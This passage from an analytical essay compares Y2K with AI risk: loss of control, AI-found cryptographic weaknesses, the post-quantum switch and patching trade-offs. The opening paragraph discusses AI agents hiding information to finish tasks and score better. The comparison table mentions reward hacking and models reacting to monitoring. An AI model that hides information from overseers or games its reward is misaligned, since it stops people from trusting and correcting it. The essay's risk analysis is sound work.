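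Her sequence has several steps, all of which must happen. If there are five, and each has an even chance given the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is about 3 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is 33 per cent. One reader suggested a simpler description than "rogue agency": the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and hiding information helped them do it. This may be right about their motives, but it is not very comforting, because an agent with no wish for power could still follow much the same path if it led to a better score.

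Evidence from Y2K can't settle the argument over loss of control, because people stayed in control of the machines in every Y2K failure. The earlier calculation of when waiting is cheaper than repairing in advance depends on the owner being able to repair the system after it fails. If loss of control is permanent, no repair is possible, and even a small chance of it can justify spending a lot beforehand. If people can always switch a system off, the calculation applies to AI as it did to payroll programs, and the main task is to notice failures early.

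Repair after failure is a reasonable policy for accidents wherever somebody would notice the error. For misuse, it depends on whether the harm can be reversed, since a bank can refund stolen money but nobody can undo an epidemic. For loss of control, the evidence from 2026 makes it unsafe to assume that a failure would be visible, and leaves open whether one could be permanent. Whether or not it could be, it makes sense to isolate AI agents and keep records that they cannot alter.

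### Feature by feature

The last column gives the confidence that the evidence allows in the judgement beside it.

| Feature | Y2K | AI | Does it carry over? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dependence | Banks and utilities relied on old code | Banks and utilities are adopting AI | Yes, for accidents | High |
| Known date | 1 January 2000 | None; thresholds are open to dispute | No | High |
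| Known mechanism | A subtraction that anyone could follow | Reward hacking, observed but hard to predict | Partly | Medium |
| Test that reproduces the failure | Set the clock forward | Tests exist, but models may behave differently in them | Yes for many accidents; weakly for loss of control | Medium |
| Known repair | Four standard methods | Fallbacks for accidents, partial safeguards against misuse, no reliable method for alignment | Only for accidents | High |
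| Fault that nobody wanted | Removing it cost nothing of value | The hazard is tied to abilities that companies sell | No | High |
| Passive fault | The same in a test as in use | Attackers adapt, and models sometimes react to monitoring | Only for accidents | Medium |
| Agreement among experts | On the fault, though not on the harm | On accidents and misuse; deep disagreement about loss of control | Partly | High |
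| Who gains from the warning | Consultants and suppliers | AI companies, though some who warn have given up money | Partly | Medium |
| Who pays for the response | The owner, who also benefits | The careful developer, while rivals gain | No, except for firms that use AI | Medium |
| Spillovers | One good correction protected many | One careless developer could harm many; shared methods still help | Mostly reversed | Medium |
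| Repair after a first failure | Almost always possible | Usually possible for accidents; disputed for loss of control | Depends on the warning | Low for loss of control |

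## Is replacing weak software and encryption the closest repeat of Y2K?

The danger of AI-assisted break-ins resembles Y2K much more closely than loss of control of AI does. AI systems have become good at finding weaknesses in software and encryption already in use, so owners have to find the weak systems and repair or replace them before criminals or hostile governments get in.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The methods that protect most websites and bank logins rely on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the key. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems. Cryptographers have designed replacements based on other problems, called post-quantum cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the official versions.

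### What governments and companies announced

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), it also told them to find and remove several older methods, some of which protect ordinary websites.

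Britain's cybersecurity officials confirmed the discovery and saw "no immediate threat", according to a news report in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). On 3 December NIST (2026) asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published their own short joint account (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. NIST's post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also moved up the switch of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

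That schedule is better evidence than the announcement, because it will cost both companies money. The British confirmation also helps, although the British were assessing the same secret findings. Neither shows how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, called the matter "a big deal" and advised people to assume the worst about the two main families of older methods. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one widely used method was broken, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). But cryptographers call a method broken once somebody finds an attack faster than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

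### The lattice papers are a separate matter

On 30 November, a few days before these announcements, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The withheld findings concern the methods those standards will replace, and the companies say the findings are unrelated to the lattice research.

Daly's *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, received the lattice research on 16 November. The panel judged that the attack fell far short of compromising NIST's standards and would need quantum computers far beyond today's. It advised organisations to continue switching from the older methods, because a much smaller quantum computer could break those. NIST's statement of confidence in its standards also referred to research that Anthropic had reported.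 The security researcher Christopher Soghoian takes this to mean the lattice papers, so the statement reveals little about the secret findings.

Confusing the two could do harm, because someone who heard only that AI had found a weakness in the new cryptography might decide to keep the old.

### Flaws in ordinary software

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

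A flaw that nobody can exploit is a real fault, but like the wrong date on Anderson's heart recorder, it may not need urgent repair. As AI models get better at exploiting flaws, more of the known ones become dangerous, so a company may have to reconsider faults it had decided not to fix.

The head start was short, because in June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. That month the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning about hospitals and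 water plants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories also said AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Some signatories sell both the models that find the flaws and the tools that fix them.

The repairs can themselves cause faults. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to such work. This is one official explanation for one outage, so it shows that rushed patching can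 do damage but not that it caused all of them.

### Who draws the comparison

Daly, writing for a corporate finance magazine, raised the prospect of repair projects on a scale not seen since Y2K. He cited Gartner's old estimate that Y2K would cost the world $300 billion to $600 billion, or roughly $600 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money. The top of that range is above later estimates of what the world spent. His article was also about the lattice papers, which did not make any new repairs necessary. The large cost would come from the switch organisations already had to make.

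Soghoian's comparison is more careful because it concerns how the work will be done. He fears "a Y2K-style upgrade, except rapid, without Y2K's years of planning and testing". He argues that a hurried switch would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. The Y2K record supports him, since the worst American failure of the rollover came from a repair that staff had never tested as a whole.

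Others resist the comparison's sense of emergency. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the switch a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Two days later, the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses, though they too saw no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Matthew Green had argued in July that AI could hardly have become good at code-breaking at a better time, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

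### What is the same

As with Y2K, the cause is an old design choice in a vast number of systems, and a repair exists. The National Security Agency told owners to list where they use cryptography, update what they can and contain what they cannot repair, advice that would have been familiar to a Y2K manager. Like date fields, encryption must use a format that both ends of a connection understand, so the old and new methods have to run side by side for a while.

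Most organisations will depend on their suppliers. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in backing the faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A fix from any of them could reach millions of customers with almost no effort on the customers' part, much as corrected American software reached Italy. A small company may therefore be wise to wait for its suppliers, but a bank that wrote its own payment system has to start now.

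Many organizations depend on the same suppliers, so a delay at one supplier can delay them all. The government must also test and approve encryption products before its agencies may rely on them. President Trump's order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, told officials to speed up those approvals and look for ways to share tools, training and purchasing.

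As before 2000, more companies know about the problem than have acted on it. Mark Horvath, an analyst at Gartner, told Daly that only about 15 per cent of the companies working with Gartner had set aside money and begun to switch. Those companies are not a random sample, and Gartner sells advice on the subject, as it did before 2000. But the figure is plausible, because the deadlines were years away until December.

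### No midnight to work towards

Officials have set many deadlines for the encryption switch, and they can change all of them. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reported in late October on NIST's final timetable, set out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). About five weeks later, according to Soghoian, NIST was preparing a faster one. The White House order requires agencies to protect the exchange of keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, by the end of 2031. TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* (2026), an opinion article that also refers to "the next Y2K", gives 2029 as Google's target and 2034 as that of the G7 countries. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) mentions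 a deadline for national security systems that falls on 1 January, coincidentally the same day of the year as Y2K.

No computer will fail because its owner missed one of these dates, and a system whose owner met them all may already have lost its secrets. The security agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb shows when that matters. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the switch will take and *z* the years until somebody can break the old method. Some data is exposed if

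*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for ten years, needs four years to switch encryption, and has eight years before an attacker can break the old encryption. Ten plus four is 14, which is more than eight, so it is already too late to protect everything. An attacker who copies the hospital's traffic during the switch could eventually read four years of records while they were still sensitive. If the hospital switched in one year, it would expose only one year of records.

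Finishing early therefore matters more for encryption than it did for Y2K. A bank that finished its Y2K work in June 1999 was hardly safer at the rollover than one that finished in December, but replacing weak encryption a month sooner protects another month of data. Digital signatures are more like Y2K, because a forger usually has to break the method while people still rely on it.

Ordinary software flaws involve a different trade-off, between patching quickly and testing the patch first. Suppose, for illustration, that two weeks of testing cuts the chance that the patch causes an outage from 5 to 1 per cent, and that each week without the patch carries a 2 per cent chance of a break-in. Testing then lowers the risk of an outage by four points and raises the risk of a break-in by about four. If a break-in would do more harm than an outage, installing the patch at once is the better choice.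 A hospital whose outage could harm patients might reasonably test first. Y2K teams rarely faced this choice, because date faults did not become more dangerous during testing.

The work also has no clear end. An attacker who studies new encryption may find a way to break it, which was not a risk with four-digit years. In July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. This is why Otto puts the ability to change algorithms quickly ahead of relying on any one of them. New code also keeps introducing flaws. Replacing encryption is therefore the closer repeat of Y2K, and patching software is more like permanent maintenance.

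### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

No company can test the December findings itself the way it could test its own programs for date faults. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the government had not specified the affected systems.

Not every finding has to be kept secret. In a post about Anthropic's July results, Green's blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained that anyone could easily check the HAWK result by running the code. Subtler results need a formal proof, and experts have to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. But publishing a working attack on cryptography that protects banks would help criminals more than sceptics, so the companies had a good reason to withhold it.

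The secrecy may soon extend to the research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the agency was considering sweeping limits on such work at AI companies. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the agency had already stopped the research and had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at any findings. He adds that many cryptographers distrust the agency, and that only people with classified access can say whether it already knew of the weaknesses. If the switch goes well and nothing happens, the public may again be unable to tell whether the danger was real.

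### What to write down now

Nobody collected the Y2K evidence properly while it existed. The White House order requires officials to send some records to one another but does not require them to publish any. The first annual report on national security systems, for example, is due to the president by 19 December 2026.

| Record | What the June order provides | What an evaluation would also need |
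|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Agencies review lists of their most important systems; guidance on listing the cryptography inside products is due by March 2027 | Lists from private firms, dated before the work begins |
| Spending | A search for savings, with no required total | The extra cost, kept apart from replacements the owner had already planned |
| Test results | A trial switch of some NIST systems by the end of 2027 | Tests that found nothing, and whether anyone could exploit each flaw where it was |
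| Systems left unrepaired | Agency plans and deadlines | The reason for leaving each system, and what happened to it |
| Damage from repairs | Nothing | The cause and length of each outage |
| Forecasts | Nothing | An event, a date and a probability |

The last row would be the easiest to fill. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance that an AI-assisted attack will close a water plant in one of those five countries before the end of 2027 could be scored, but "months, not years" cannot, because it has no end date.

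Systems still waiting for repairs could provide the comparison that Y2K never had. Suppliers often send out updates in batches. If a supplier chose the order at random, researchers could compare break-ins and outages at customers who received an update early with those at customers who received it late. Otherwise, careful organisations would tend to patch first, and their better record might have little to do with the patch. Even with a random order, attackers might move on to unpatched victims, so the comparison could overstate how much harm the patch prevented overall. Suppliers should randomise only updates that they could not deliver to everyone at once, since delaying one on purpose would put people at risk.

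This would not work for encryption, because someone who copies traffic and decrypts it years later leaves the victim no sign to count. The evidence about the danger is in the secret findings. Anthropic and OpenAI could now publish digital fingerprints of their reports, short codes that reveal nothing about a document but would change if anyone altered it. Once most systems had switched, the companies could release the reports, and outsiders could confirm that the documents were unchanged and judge how serious the weaknesses had been in December 2026.

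Someone would have to keep the other records until then. The Senate committee on Y2K disbanded two months after the rollover, while the federal deadlines for encryption run to 2031 and NIST's October timetable to 2035. A national audit office would be a better choice than a temporary task force, provided it starts before owners replace the old systems and throw away the test results.
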